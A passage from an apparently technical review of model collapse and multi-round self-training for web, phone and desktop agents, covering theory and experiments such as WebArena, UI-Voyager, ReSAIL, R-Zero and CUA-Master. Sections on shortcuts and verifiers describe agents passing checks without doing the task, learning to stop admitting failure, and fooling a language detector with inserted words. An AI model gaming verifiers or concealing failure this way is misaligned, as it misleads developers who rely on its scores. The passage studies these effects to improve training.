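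These results assume that each round's data completely replaces the last round's and that nobody filters it. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) notes that under full replacement, the loss of variance is inevitable however large the model is. The rate from Suresh and colleagues also assumes a nearly optimal fit to a simple curve, so a neural network could lose variety faster.

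Shumailov and colleagues also tested a small language model, OPT-125m, by fine-tuning it on Wikipedia text and then training each new generation on text produced by the previous one. Later generations predicted real text less well. Given a passage about church architecture, the ninth generation wrote about jackrabbits with tails of various colors. When the researchers included a random 10 percent of the original data in each generation's training, performance fell only slightly. That run also made ten passes over the data instead of five, so the original data may not fully explain the difference.

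### How rare behaviors disappear

Web agents mostly choose among separate actions, and here the losses can come sooner. Suppose an agent scrolls inside a filter panel in 1 of every 200 trajectories, and its successor trains on 500 of them. The chance that the sample contains no such trajectory is

$$\left(1-\tfrac1{200}\right)^{500}\approx 0.08$$

If the successor copies the frequencies in its data exactly, it will never scroll inside a panel, and neither will any later version trained only on its output. A behavior that survives the first round can still disappear in a later one. Using a formula from Suresh and colleagues, the chance that it has gone by round $k$ is about $e^{-npg_k}$, where $p$ is its original frequency, $g_1=1$ and $g_{k+1}=1-e^{-g_k}$:

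| Trajectories per round | Gone after 1 round | After 2 | After 3 | After 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 8% | 21% | 31% | 46% |
| 2,000 | less than 0.01% | 0.2% | 0.9% | 4% |

A corpus can contain hundreds of behaviors this rare, so a developer with 500 trajectories per round should expect to lose many of them.

A real agent doesn't copy frequencies exactly. It starts from a model trained on a lot of other data, so it may still scroll inside a panel even with no examples of it, especially if each round starts again from the original model. But output settings like MolmoWeb's can remove an uncommon action at once, much faster than chance does.

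### Keeping the original data

In practice developers rarely throw away their old data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing the data each round with adding to it. They analyzed linear regression with $d$ inputs, noise of variance $\sigma^2$ and $T$ examples per round. The test error after $n$ rounds is

$$E_{\text{replace}}=\frac{\sigma^2d}{T-d-1}\;n,\qquad E_{\text{add}}=\frac{\sigma^2d}{T-d-1}\sum_{i=1}^n\frac1{i^2}$$

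The sum never exceeds $\pi^2/6\approx1.64$. When the data arriving in round $i$ is only a fraction $1/i$ of the total, its noise moves the model by that fraction, and squaring gives $1/i^2$. They also considered a set that grows just as fast but contains only output from the latest model. Relative to the first model, the errors are:

| Training data | Round 1 | Round 5 | Round 10 | Round 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
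| Replaced each round | 1 | 5 | 10 | 100 |
| Replaced, but growing in size | 1 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| Original data and every later round | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.6 |

This analysis assumes that the original examples stay in the set, that every round adds the same amount of generated data, and that the errors in that data are random and average out.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained language models of 9 to 125 million parameters on short children's stories. The error rose when they replaced the existing data with the models' output, and stayed level or fell when they added the output to the existing data. With replacement, the error rose faster if the models sampled at a low temperature. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the fixed data that kept the models stable was itself synthetic.

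In models that generated pictures of faces, error still rose slowly when the data accumulated, and details such as glasses disappeared. A low average error can therefore hide the loss of rare features, which for a web agent might be sliders or filter panels.

Other researchers, quoted in *Position* (2025), think that accumulating data is not enough and that collapse generally persists unless the synthetic share of the data shrinks to almost nothing. The two sides seem to be using different standards. In the regression example, the model in round 10 has about 1.5 times the first model's error, which counts as stable. But a model trained on ten rounds' worth of real data would have only about a tenth of the first model's error. Old data can keep an agent from getting worse, but more of the agent's own output doesn't replace new real examples.

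### Selecting good examples with a verifier

Self-training also differs from these experiments because a verifier discards some of the output. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, asked how good a verifier must be to prevent collapse. In their model, a generator labels examples as one of two classes and gets a share $p$ wrong. The verifier keeps a correct example with probability $\phi$ and a wrong one with probability $\psi$. With unlimited data, a model trained on the kept examples becomes perfectly accurate if $p$ is below

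$$p_\star=\frac1{1+\psi/\phi}$$

and gets everything wrong if $p$ is above it. This breakdown point is where exactly half of the kept labels are wrong. With the WebVoyager judge's error rates on Fara-7B's attempts, it comes when 63 percent of attempts fail. The sharp switch would not carry over to a web agent, because wrong actions differ from one another, whereas here every wrong label is the same opposite answer.

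Feng and colleagues also trained a model to compute the eigenvalues of small matrices. A new model trained on 10 million of its unfiltered answers did worse than the original, but filtering the answers with a perfect verifier nearly doubled the accuracy. The original model was also poor at identifying its own correct answers. When it produced 50 candidate answers, at least one was right 60 percent of the time, but the one it ranked highest was right only 19 percent of the time.

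A stronger model isn't necessarily a better verifier. In a test on news summaries written by Llama 2, examples chosen by Llama 3 were about as useful for training as a random selection, even though Llama 3 wrote better summaries. Examples that Llama 2 picked from its own summaries were more useful, perhaps because it favored ones that were easy to learn.

The theorem covers a single round and assumes that the verifier judges each example independently. Correct examples can outweigh random mistakes, but more data doesn't help if the verifier always accepts the same faulty strategy. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) analyzed repeated filtering in linear regression and found that the model converges to the verifier's knowledge. If the verifier is slightly biased, the model improves at first and then levels off or gets worse.

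### Real pages and invented pages

The models in these studies generate their training text, pictures or labels themselves. A web agent's trajectory is only partly generated. Its probability is a product of two kinds of term:

$$p(\tau\mid I)=p(o_1)\prod_{t}\pi(a_t\mid c_t)\;P(o_{t+1}\mid c_t,a_t)$$

The agent $\pi$ chooses the actions, and $P$ describes how the website responds. On a live site, the responses come from the website itself. If the agent clicks "Best" to sort flights by price, the next page shows the actual order, and every round adds new pages that can contradict the mistake. But the agent's actions still determine which pages it sees, so if it never opens a filter panel, its data will contain no open panels.

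In a learned simulator such as WebWorld, a model also writes the pages. *FABRIC* (Verma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar approach for agents that use business software. Language models write the task, the software functions, the agent's calls to them and the results, without any working software. Automatic checks confirm that the records have the right format, and a model judges their quality, but neither can show that a real system would have returned those results.

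A simulator that never changes makes the same kinds of error every round, but one that also trains on the agent's trajectories could drift along with the agent. For example, if both train on a booking that the simulator confirmed without a passenger's name, the agent learns to skip the name and the simulator learns to confirm bookings without one.

In the most relevant large experiment, *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) pre-trained more than 1,000 language models on ordinary web text, web pages that a model had rephrased, and textbooks that a model had written from scratch. Rephrased pages caused no degradation, while the results for textbooks fit the predictions of model collapse. This suggests that starting from real text offers some protection, and live web pages might do the same for an agent. However, the study covered only one round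 of training on model output, and the textbooks differed from the web pages in style and subject as well as origin.

New material may also explain why Llama 2 could improve by selecting among its own summaries. Feng and colleagues point out that it summarized many news articles it hadn't trained on, which provided new information. The eigenvalue model did not improve when it selected the answers it ranked highest for the same kind of problem. An agent that visits new websites each round is closer to the Llama 2 case.

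### How a shortcut takes over

An agent trained on real pages can still learn the wrong strategy if the verifier passes that strategy more often than the right one. Suppose an agent looking for the cheapest nonstop flight uses two strategies equally often. The sound strategy is to set the filters and compare the fares, which passes the verifier 60 percent of the time, and every pass is correct. The shortcut is to copy a fare from a search snippet, which passes 80 percent of the time but actually succeeds only 30 percent of the time.

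Let $x_k$ be the shortcut's share of attempts after $k$ rounds. If each new agent reproduces the mix of strategies among the accepted attempts,

$$x_{k+1}=\frac{0.8\,x_k}{0.8\,x_k+0.6\,(1-x_k)},\qquad\text{so}\qquad\frac{x_{k+1}}{1-x_{k+1}}=\frac43\cdot\frac{x_k}{1-x_k}$$

The odds of the shortcut grow by a third every round:

| Round | Shortcut's share | Accepted by the verifier | Truly successful | Failures that the verifier accepts |
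|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 70% | 45% | 45% |
| 1 | 57% | 71% | 43% | 50% |
| 3 | 70% | 74% | 39% | 58% |
| 5 | 81% | 76% | 36% | 63% |

After five rounds, the measured success rate has risen from 70 to 76 percent, while the true rate has fallen from 45 to 36 percent. A developer who watches only the verifier's score would see steady progress. The verifier hasn't changed, but its false positive rate has risen from 45 to 63 percent because more of the failures are now of the kind it can't detect. Checking it against human labels before the first round would therefore underestimate its false positive rate in later rounds.

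The same loop can also improve the agent. In this example, the verifier accepts about 71 percent of the shortcut's failures. If it accepted only 20 percent, the shortcut would pass 44 percent of the time and training would favor the sound strategy. After five rounds, the shortcut's share would be 17 percent and true success would be 55 percent. Training favors the shortcut only when the verifier accepts more than 43 percent of the shortcut's failures. The verifier's average false positive rate over all tasks doesn't show whether its rate for a particular shortcut is above that threshold.

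The rates in this calculation are invented, and real strategies are harder to separate. But research on other kinds of model supports the mechanism. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) concludes that wrong answers accepted by a verifier set a minimum for the student's error. This minimum persists from round to round, and measurements inside the loop can't detect it.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) shows that models readily adapt to a verifier's quirks. The researchers used reinforcement learning with a verifier that rejected every answer in English. A Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, while an OLMo model learned to insert repeated English words that fooled the language detector. Both then improved at the task itself, so rejecting good answers mainly delayed their progress.

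False positives appear to do more damage than false negatives. *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (2026) trained coding models on their own filtered solutions, always with 944 examples. Making 25 percent of the examples false positives lowered the success rate by 1.58 points, while removing three quarters of the correct solutions to every problem lowered it by only 0.03 points. Unlike this even removal, a verifier that rejects one sound strategy more often than others would also change the mix of strategies, as in the flight example.

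Repeated attempts can make the problem worse. Suppose the verifier wrongly accepts 2 percent of attempts at a task that the agent can't do. With 64 attempts, there is a 73 percent chance that at least one bad example enters the data. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) describes this effect in mathematical reasoning and calls heavy sampling a "probability amplifier". A developer who keeps retrying the hardest tasks until something passes will tend to collect the verifier's mistakes.

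### What old and human data do to the shortcut

Keeping every round's accepted attempts slows the spread of the shortcut but doesn't stop it. If each round adds the same number of attempts, the shortcut's share after five rounds is 66 percent instead of 81 percent. The share keeps rising because the shortcut is more common in each new batch of accepted attempts than in all the attempts the agent made that round. The bound that Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved doesn't apply here, because the verifier's error is always in the same direction.

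Human recordings help more if they don't contain the shortcut. If they make up a share $h$ of each round's training data and cover the same tasks, the shortcut's share settles at $1-4h$, or at zero if $h$ is at least a quarter. Raising the human share from 10 to 20 percent therefore lowers the level at which the shortcut settles from 60 to 20 percent. The exact figures depend on the invented pass rates, but they show why a small share of human data may be too little against a strongly favored shortcut. This is also a reason to keep human recordings even if, like MolmoWeb's, they don't raise benchmark scores.

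### Many corpora from a few teachers

The loops described so far involve one agent, but separate developers also train their agents on output from the same few models, such as Gemini. If Gemini tends to ignore a "Nonstop" filter when searching for flights, agents from unrelated teams may learn to ignore it too. A developer who compares two of these agents may then mistake their agreement for evidence that they are right.

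Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, studied when models that learn from one another collapse. A model collapses when its error grows without limit compared with that of a model trained on the same amount of real data. They draw an arrow from each source of data to every model that trains on it. Real data is a stable source, and so is a model that no longer changes. A model collapses if it learns, directly or through others, from any model that no stable source reaches by following the arrows.

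A frozen teacher with several students is therefore safe from this kind of collapse, even if the students train on nothing else. But if the teacher starts to train only on its students' output, it is no longer a stable source. Wu and colleagues give an example in which adding one such link makes all five models collapse, including one that also receives real data. An agent that trains on its own attempts and a steady share of human recordings doesn't collapse, because it receives the recordings every round.

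They proved the condition for linear regression and for a broad class of estimators that minimize an average loss. The proofs assume that all the models have the same target, that every source supplies at least a fixed share of the data each round, and that training continues indefinitely without a verifier. A few rounds of filtered training on web tasks satisfy few of these assumptions. The stability result also doesn't cover a bias that the teacher had from the start. For example, a frozen Gemini that ignores a website's filter would pass on that habit without making it worse.

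The developers' own papers show that many corpora share teachers. It is less certain that this makes web agents fail in the same ways. Kim and colleagues found that models tend to choose the same wrong answers, but this is only indirect support because they tested multiple-choice questions. A complete loop would also require new teachers to train on their students' trajectories. Public data such as MolmoWeb's makes that possible but doesn't show that any teacher has done so.

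### Agents that change the web they learn from

Agents can also affect one another through the websites they use. For example, an agent might write a favorable review of a kettle because it was the first search result. A later agent looking for a well-reviewed kettle reads that review, recommends the same kettle and perhaps posts another favorable review. The kettle's lead can grow even if neither agent trains on the other's actions. If a developer records the second agent, the trajectory will contain a real web page that another model partly wrote.

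Fine-tuning wouldn't directly teach the agent to write such reviews, only to act on them, because page text isn't part of the training loss. The reviews could also enter the general text used to train the next language model, which future agents would be built on.

There is good evidence for part of this loop. Wu and colleagues cite studies that found model-written material on the web, in benchmarks and even in the work of paid annotators. Human recordings of web tasks could have the same problem, because a crowdworker could let an agent do the task. But those studies don't measure how much web agents post or how their posts affect later agents, so the kettle example is plausible but has little direct evidence. Agents that collect training data probably contribute few posts, since systems such as FaraGen stop before posting, so most would come from agents in everyday use.

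Adding model-written text doesn't always make training worse. In Kang and colleagues' experiments with large data budgets, models trained on one third rephrased pages and two thirds ordinary web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on ordinary text alone. Shumailov and colleagues still recommend preserving access to original data, because it is unclear how to track model-written text at the scale of the web. For web agents, this is only a partial solution, because a recording from before agents were common contains no reviews written by agents but may show a website that now works differently.

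## What happened when agents were trained on their own attempts over several rounds

Several teams have run this loop and tested the agent after each round. Some agents kept improving until the researchers stopped, while others fell back to their starting level or below it. The earliest experiments used websites, but most later ones used phones, desktop software, text games or mathematics, where attempts are easier to repeat and check. Those experiments are only indirect evidence about web agents.

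### The loop and its three main choices

Let $\pi_k$ be the agent after $k$ rounds and $V$ the verifier. One round of the simplest version has four steps:

1. Draw a set of tasks $\mathcal{I}_k$.
2. Have $\pi_k$ attempt each task, once or several times.
3. Keep the accepted attempts, $\mathcal{D}_k=\{\tau\sim\pi_k(\cdot\mid I):\ I\in\mathcal{I}_k,\ V(\tau)=1\}$.
4. Fine-tune on them to get $\pi_{k+1}$, and start again.

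The developer has to decide which model step 4 starts from. Continuing from the latest agent keeps what it has learned, but a bad habit stays in its parameters even if the developer later deletes the examples that caused it. Deleting those examples and restarting from the original model removes the habit.

The developer also decides whether to continue training on the latest round's attempts alone or restart training on everything collected so far. Restarting takes more computing. With 10,000 accepted attempts per round, training for five rounds means processing 50,000 attempts if each round continues on new data, or 150,000 if each round restarts on all the data.

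Each round can repeat the same tasks or use new ones. If the tasks don't change, an agent that can solve 30 of 100 will mostly collect demonstrations of the same 30 again. New tasks take the agent to new pages, but the program that writes them can start to repeat certain patterns.

### An early test on WebArena

In *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve at Web Agent Tasks*, Patel, Hofmarcher and colleagues (2024) trained Qwen-1.5-72B, an open model, on its own attempts over several rounds. Before training, the model completed only 58 of WebArena's 812 tasks. An agent that always answers "N/A" completes 38, because some tasks count a refusal as correct.

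They used no outside verifier. They discarded an attempt if the agent wrote that the task was impossible or that it couldn't continue, if it gave no real answer, or if an error occurred. This left 58 attempts, 25 correct and 33 wrong.

The researchers then trained the model on three mixtures. Mixture A contained steps from the accepted attempts. Mixture C contained examples the model had invented without using a website, such as one about subscribing to a premium plan for the writing tool Grammarly. For each example, the model wrote a task, a plan, the accessibility tree of one page along the way and the next action. Mixture B combined A and C.

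| Training data | Tasks completed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 58 | 7.14% |
| Mixture A: accepted attempts | 72 | 8.87% |
| Mixture B: accepted attempts and invented examples | 76 | 9.36% |
| Mixture C: invented examples only | 50 | 6.16% |
| Mixture A, after a second round | 68 | 8.37% |

The best result is a relative gain of 31 percent, but that amounts to 18 more tasks completed. The agent was also trained on its own attempts at the test tasks, although the researchers did not use the correct answers to choose the training data.

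The totals don't show that the agent also lost some abilities. Patel and colleagues sorted the tasks into 136 kinds and counted a kind as mastered if the agent solved at least one example. After training on mixture A, the agent gained nine mastered kinds, including measuring walking distances on a map, and lost four, including opening the code changes assigned to the user for review.

The second round shows how a weak filter can get worse as the agent changes:

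| Accepted attempts | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 25 | 33 |
| Wrong | 33 | 98 |
| Total | 58 | 131 |

When the new agent's attempt at a task failed the filter, the researchers used the original agent's attempt if that had passed. Up to 33 of the 98 wrong attempts could therefore be left over from the first round. At least 65 came from the new agent, about twice as many as the original agent produced on the same tasks. This is probably because the filter depends on the agent admitting failure. The training data contained no such admissions, so the new agent probably learned to make fewer of them, even when it had failed.

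The agent from the second round solved four fewer tasks than the agent from the first, a difference that could be due to chance. But the number of attempts the filter accepted had more than doubled, so a developer who looked only at that number would have expected a large improvement.

Later web agents changed the tasks between rounds. According to the related-work survey in *CUA-Master*, WebRL builds new tasks from those the agent failed, and WebEvolver improves a simulator of the web alongside the agent. Yu and colleagues argue that these loops still depend mainly on what the model already knows, which can reinforce its biases and lead to smaller gains each round.

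### A phone agent that kept improving

Plain rejection sampling produced its clearest improvement on phone tasks. In *UI-Voyager*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model this way for AndroidWorld, the phone-task benchmark that vivo also used. The model's success rate rose from 37 percent to 64.0 percent after one round and 73.2 percent after three.

Two features of this experiment probably helped. The verifier was a set of rules that checked the state of the apps directly, so an agent could not pass just by claiming it had succeeded. Each round also used new tasks, which a generator made by changing details such as times, quantities and file names in existing task templates.

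Of the 36-point gain, 27 points came from the first round, in which Qwen models of several sizes made the attempts, so the small model was partly learning from larger ones. The two later rounds, in which the agent trained on its own attempts, added about 9. Some of the early gain may also have come from adapting to a different harness, since the starting figure is lower than the 45.3 percent that the model's developers had reported.

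The templates came from AndroidWorld, so the agent practiced variations of its test tasks. Its scores therefore don't show how it would do with unfamiliar apps. Lin and colleagues also ran a fourth round but used the agent from the third for their next experiments.

Those experiments suggest that rejection sampling is a good way to start. Reinforcement learning from the original model took about 175 training steps to reach the level of a single round of rejection sampling. Starting from the third round's agent, two standard reinforcement learning methods leveled off at about 76 percent. A method that corrects failed attempts at the point where they diverge from successful ones reached 81.0 percent.

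### How an agent can become a worse teacher

Other self-training methods also use failed attempts. In self-distillation, the same model acts as teacher and student, but the teacher gets a hint. Suppose an agent in a household game has to heat an egg and spends most of its attempt searching cupboards before it finds the egg in the fridge. After the attempt, the model writes a summary with the advice to open the fridge first. Only the teacher sees this summary, and training moves the student's predictions toward the teacher's.

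Write $h$ for what has happened so far in the game and $c$ for the hint. The student $\pi^S$ learns by reducing

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(\pi^S(\cdot\mid h)\,\|\,\pi^T(\cdot\mid h,c)\bigr)$$

which measures how far its predictions without the hint are from those of the teacher $\pi^T$ with it. The trained student then plays new games and becomes the teacher for the next round.

Jin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAIL*, tested this over three rounds in two text games, ALFWorld (household tasks) and TextCraft (crafting items from ingredients). Each round continued from the latest model and replaced the old attempts with new ones. These are the success rates on unseen household tasks for Qwen3-8B, which started at 57.0 percent:

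| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain rejection sampling | 60.4% | 61.2% | 63.8% |
| Imitating the hinted teacher's written responses (EPD) | 62.0% | 56.0% | 46.6% |
| Self-distillation, offline version of SDPO | 66.1% | 64.1% | 49.2% |
| Self-distillation, OEL | 66.7% | 61.7% | 41.4% |
| SDPO with the ReSAIL repair | 72.1% | 73.2% | 75.3% |
| OEL with the ReSAIL repair | 70.8% | 73.4% | 78.4% |

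OEL went from the best of the four unrepaired methods after one round to the worst after three. Plain rejection sampling gained only 6.8 points, but it didn't collapse. In most of the other settings it stayed within about 4 points of its starting level, although the 8-billion-parameter model fell from 64.0 to 58.7 percent on the crafting game.

Rejection sampling and EPD both use ordinary fine-tuning, but only EPD collapsed. Rejection sampling trains on actions that led to success in the game, whereas EPD trains on actions the teacher would have written with a hint, which are never carried out. The student also can't see the hint that made those actions sensible. Either difference could explain the collapse.

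Jin and colleagues traced the decline to the teacher, which was the model itself working with hints. They gave the models from each round the same tasks and hints to test whether they could still use the hints. For the 4-billion-parameter model, with part of the repair already in place, the success rate with hints fell from 61.5 percent after one round to 44.8 percent after three. By then the hints had stopped helping, since the model scored 45.6 percent without them. Training targeted only the model's behavior without hints, but the same parameters also control its behavior with them, so each round produced a worse teacher for the next.

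### The two parts of the repair

Part of the repair is to train only on selected steps. At each step, the software compares the teacher's predictions with and without the hint. In the household game, it trains on only the 5 percent of steps where the hint changes those predictions most, such as when the agent must choose between the cupboard and the fridge. It also balances the loss so that an attempt with many selected steps doesn't dominate.

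The choice of steps matters as well as their number. After one round, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 57.3 percent on unseen tasks with this selection, 45.8 percent with a random 5 percent of steps, and 40.4 percent with the steps where the hint made the least difference.

The other part, retention, protects the next teacher. It adds a penalty when the student's predictions with the hint move away from the current teacher's:

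$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{selected steps}}+\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(\pi^S(\cdot\mid h,c)\,\|\,\pi^T(\cdot\mid h,c)\bigr)$$

The software averages this penalty over all steps, and $\lambda$ was 0.5 for the household game. Testing the parts separately on the 4-billion-parameter model, which started at 39.6 percent, gave these results:

| Version of OEL | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
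| Unchanged | 47.1% | 46.1% | 38.5% |
| Selection only | 61.5% | 56.5% | 37.8% |
| Selection and balancing | 60.4% | 58.9% | 45.6% |
| Retention only | 49.0% | 49.7% | 53.9% |
| All three | 57.3% | 63.5% | 67.2% |

Selection made the model learn much faster in the first round but didn't prevent the decline. Retention prevented the decline but didn't speed up learning in the first round. Adding it to the other two lowered the first score by 3 points, so a developer who compared these versions after a single round would have left it out.

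The researchers also tried a penalty on the student's predictions without the hint. This version reached 65.9 percent after three rounds, 1.3 points below the full repair. Much of the benefit may therefore come from keeping the model close to its previous version in general, and less from preserving its use of hints. With hints the gap was larger, with the full repair at 70.3 percent and this version at 62.2 percent, which could matter if training continued longer.

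The evidence has other limits. Each result comes from one training run, and the reported uncertainty covers only randomness in the trained model's choice of words. Also, in the household game the agent picks from a list of allowed actions, which is much simpler than finding the right control on a web page.

### When new tasks repeat old ones

An agent's training can also stall because it stops learning anything new from its tasks. In *R-Diverse*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in R-Zero, a system in which one copy of a model writes mathematics questions and a second copy answers them. There is no answer key, so the second copy answers each question several times, and its most common answer counts as correct.

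The question writer earns the most when half of the solver's answers agree. If a share $s$ of the answers agree with the most common one, its reward is

$$\min(s,\,1-s)-\text{a penalty for repetition}$$

If five of the solver's ten answers to a question agree, the question earns 0.5 before the penalty. If nine agree, or no two agree, it earns only 0.1. This reward steers the writer toward questions at the edge of the solver's ability.

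R-Zero improved a 4-billion-parameter model's average on seven mathematics benchmarks from 42.6 to 49.1 percent in three rounds. By the fifth round, the average had fallen to 42.9 percent. An 8-billion-parameter model declined less, from 54.7 to 53.1 percent, and stayed about 4 points above its starting level.

The repetition penalty failed to detect the problem because it compared only the wording of questions within the current batch. By that measure, repetition was falling. But the writer could still reuse questions from earlier rounds, or turn a puzzle about chickens and rabbits into one about cars and wheels that takes the same steps to solve. When GPT-4o compared new questions with the most similar earlier ones, it judged 71 percent of them to be repeats at first and 84 percent later.

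Li and colleagues' system, R-Diverse, changes the penalty in two ways. It stores the questions from all earlier rounds and penalizes a new one if it is too close to any single question or to the whole collection on average. It also compares methods of solution. A model turns each question into a short Python program with neutral variable names, and the software measures how similar the programs are. The chickens and the cars then come out almost the same. About 30 percent of the solver's training questions come from earlier rounds, to keep it from losing old skills.

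With these changes, the 4-billion-parameter model's score rose from 50.7 percent after three rounds to 52.6 percent after five, and the share of repeats fell from 59 to 53 percent. Removing the memory and the old questions lowered the final score by 3.0 points, and going back to comparing wording lowered it by 2.1. R-Diverse still uses the solver's majority answer as the answer key, so wrong answers alone don't explain why R-Zero declined.

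Web tasks can repeat in the same way. Finding the cheapest blue kettle and finding the cheapest red toaster may take the same clicks on the same kind of page, but a task generator that compares only the wording would count them as different. Comparing the sequence of operations across all rounds would be closer to what R-Diverse does, although nobody has yet shown that this prevents a decline in web agents.

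### Reasoning that stops depending on the task

An agent's reasoning can become generic even when its wording varies. For example, an agent might write on both a flight page and an email page that it should examine the options and choose the one that best fits the request. It may phrase this in many ways without mentioning anything on the page.

Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, call this template collapse and found it in agents trained with reinforcement learning. These agents also learn from their own attempts, but they are updated up to 400 times, each time on a fresh batch of 128 attempts, so their training data is replaced much more often than in the other experiments.

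Developers often monitor entropy, which measures how varied the model's output is. If $X$ is the input and $Z$ the reasoning, the total variety splits into two parts:

$$H(Z)=I(X;Z)+H(Z\mid X)$$

The last term measures how much the reasoning varies for the same input. The mutual information, $I(X;Z)$, is the part of the variation that depends on the input. The usual measure tracks only the last term, so it can stay high while the reasoning loses all connection to the task.

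To estimate the missing part, the researchers calculate how likely the model would be to write each piece of reasoning for every task in the batch. If the reasoning depends on the task, it should be most likely for the task that produced it. With eight tasks in the batch, generic reasoning would be most likely for the right task only 12.5 percent of the time.

During training, this measure fell well before the success rate did, so it could serve as an early warning. Across runs with different settings, its best version had a correlation of 0.39 with task success, while the entropy measures had slightly negative correlations. That correlation of 0.39 is modest, so a developer could not rely on the measure alone.

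Wang and colleagues trace the collapse to tasks where every attempt gets about the same reward. As in PRO-CUA, the agent learns almost nothing from these tasks. Training also includes terms, applied equally to every task, that keep the model's output varied and the model close to its original version. When the rewards don't differ, these terms determine most of the update and gradually erase differences in how the agent handles different tasks.

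One remedy is to train on the tasks where rewards vary most between attempts. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability $p$, the variance of a pass-or-fail reward is $p(1-p)$. Suppose a batch has four tasks, with success rates of 50, 50, 95 and 0 percent. Their variances are 0.25, 0.25, 0.0475 and 0. A rule that keeps the highest-variance tasks until they account for 90 percent of the total variance would keep only the two 50 percent tasks.

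This filter raised a 3-billion-parameter model's best score from 12.9 to 28.9 percent on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and from 67.0 to 77.9 percent on FrozenLake, which involves crossing a slippery grid. It made almost no difference on two mathematics tasks where the model already scored above 90 percent.

The benefit on FrozenLake disappeared when the researchers made most moves random, because attempts then differed mainly by luck. Live websites have some of the same problem. If half the attempts at a task fail because a site blocks the browser, the rewards vary a lot, but little of that variation reflects the agent's reasoning.

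### Adding outside material in every round

Yu and colleagues designed CUA-Master so that the loop would not depend only on the agent's own ideas. In every round, the system collects new instructional videos and extracts tasks from them. After each round, the researchers check which applications and kinds of task the agent fails at, and collect more of those.

A model breaks each task from a video into reusable operations, such as inserting a table into a document, and records what each operation requires and how to check it. It then combines the operations into longer tasks and combines their checks into a verifier for each whole task. A developer can set the difficulty by choosing the number of operations and applications.

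Long tasks produce few successful demonstrations if every failure means starting over, so the system saves snapshots of the computer as the agent works. When an attempt fails, a model finds the earliest step that went wrong and describes the problem without giving the solution. The agent then tries again from the last good snapshot. For tasks with 40 operations in three applications, 49.8 percent of attempts eventually succeeded, compared with 14.6 percent when the agent had the same number of retries but started from the beginning each time. The researchers keep only the successful branch, so these demonstrations don't show the agent recovering from a mistake on its own.

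The three rounds of fine-tuning added 63,000, 38,000 and 14,000 tasks. Each round restarted from the same model, Qwen-3.5-27B, and trained on everything collected so far. A final stage used reinforcement learning on about 12,000 tasks. Scores on all four main benchmarks rose as the rounds went on:

| Benchmark | Original model | After all rounds |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified | 54.6 | 80.2 |
| OSWorld 2.0 | 0.8 | 36.9 |
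| WeaveBench | 13.5 | 43.9 |
| Agents' Last Exam | 1.3 | 25.0 |

The reinforcement learning stage added about 15 points on OSWorld 2.0 and Agents' Last Exam, which have the longest tasks. This implies that the fine-tuning rounds had brought the agent to roughly 22 and 10 points, respectively.

The annotator that interprets the videos, normally a more powerful model, also writes the tasks and diagnoses the failures, so these gains don't measure how well an agent can teach itself. Stronger annotators produced larger gains in every round. The agent still improved when the version from each round served as the annotator for the next, but by much less.

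The last round of fine-tuning restarted from the original model, so its result came from a single training run on 115,000 tasks. Earlier versions of the agent could influence that result only through the data. The researchers did not compare it with the result of training on 115,000 tasks collected without feedback from the agent, which they would need to do to measure the value of the feedback loop.

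### Why some agents improved and others declined

The experiments made different choices at almost every step:

| System and test | Score by round | Each round starts from | Training data | How the system judges success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues' mixture A, WebArena | 7.1, then 8.9, 8.4 | Latest agent, apparently | Mostly the latest round | Errors and the agent's own remarks |
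| UI-Voyager, phones | 37, then 64 after one round and 73 after three | Not specified | Not specified | Rules that read the state of the apps |
| OEL, household game | 57.0, then 66.7, 61.7, 41.4 | Latest agent | Latest round | The game's result, used to write hints |
| OEL with ReSAIL, household game | 57.0, then 70.8, 73.4, 78.4 | Latest agent, with a penalty for drifting | Latest round | The game's result, used to write hints |
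| R-Zero, mathematics | 42.6, then 49.1 after three rounds and 42.9 after five | Latest model | Latest round | Majority answer |
| R-Diverse, mathematics | 42.6, then 50.7 after three rounds and 52.6 after five | Latest model | About 30% from earlier rounds | Majority answer |
| CUA-Master, desktop software | 54.6, then 80.2 at the end | Original model | All rounds | A verifier for each task |

Results depended on more than whether the verifier was reliable. UI-Voyager and CUA-Master had a reliable verifier and Patel and colleagues did not, but R-Diverse kept improving with only a majority vote, and Wang and colleagues saw template collapse on puzzles with exact rewards. A good verifier prevents the agent from learning to pass the check without completing the task, but it doesn't preserve a teacher's ability to use hints or make the tasks more varied.

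New tasks aren't enough to prevent a decline in performance either. R-Zero wrote new questions in every round, and OEL collected new attempts in every round, yet both declined. R-Diverse added a check that the questions required different skills from the earlier ones.

There is better evidence that lasting improvements usually involved some limit on how far the training could drift. CUA-Master restarted from the original model, ReSAIL penalized changes to the teacher, and R-Diverse mixed in old questions. The evidence is strongest for ReSAIL, where adding the retention penalty raised the third-round score from 45.6 to 67.2 percent with everything else unchanged. Plain rejection sampling is an exception. In the household game, it kept training the latest model on new data alone and still didn't collapse, perhaps because it copied only actions that had worked.

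Help from stronger models makes the results even harder to compare. UI-Voyager learned from larger models in its first round, and CUA-Master relied on a stronger annotator throughout. ReSAIL had no such help and still gained more than 20 points on unseen household tasks. A model can therefore improve a lot from its own attempts, at least in a simple game that reports whether the model won.

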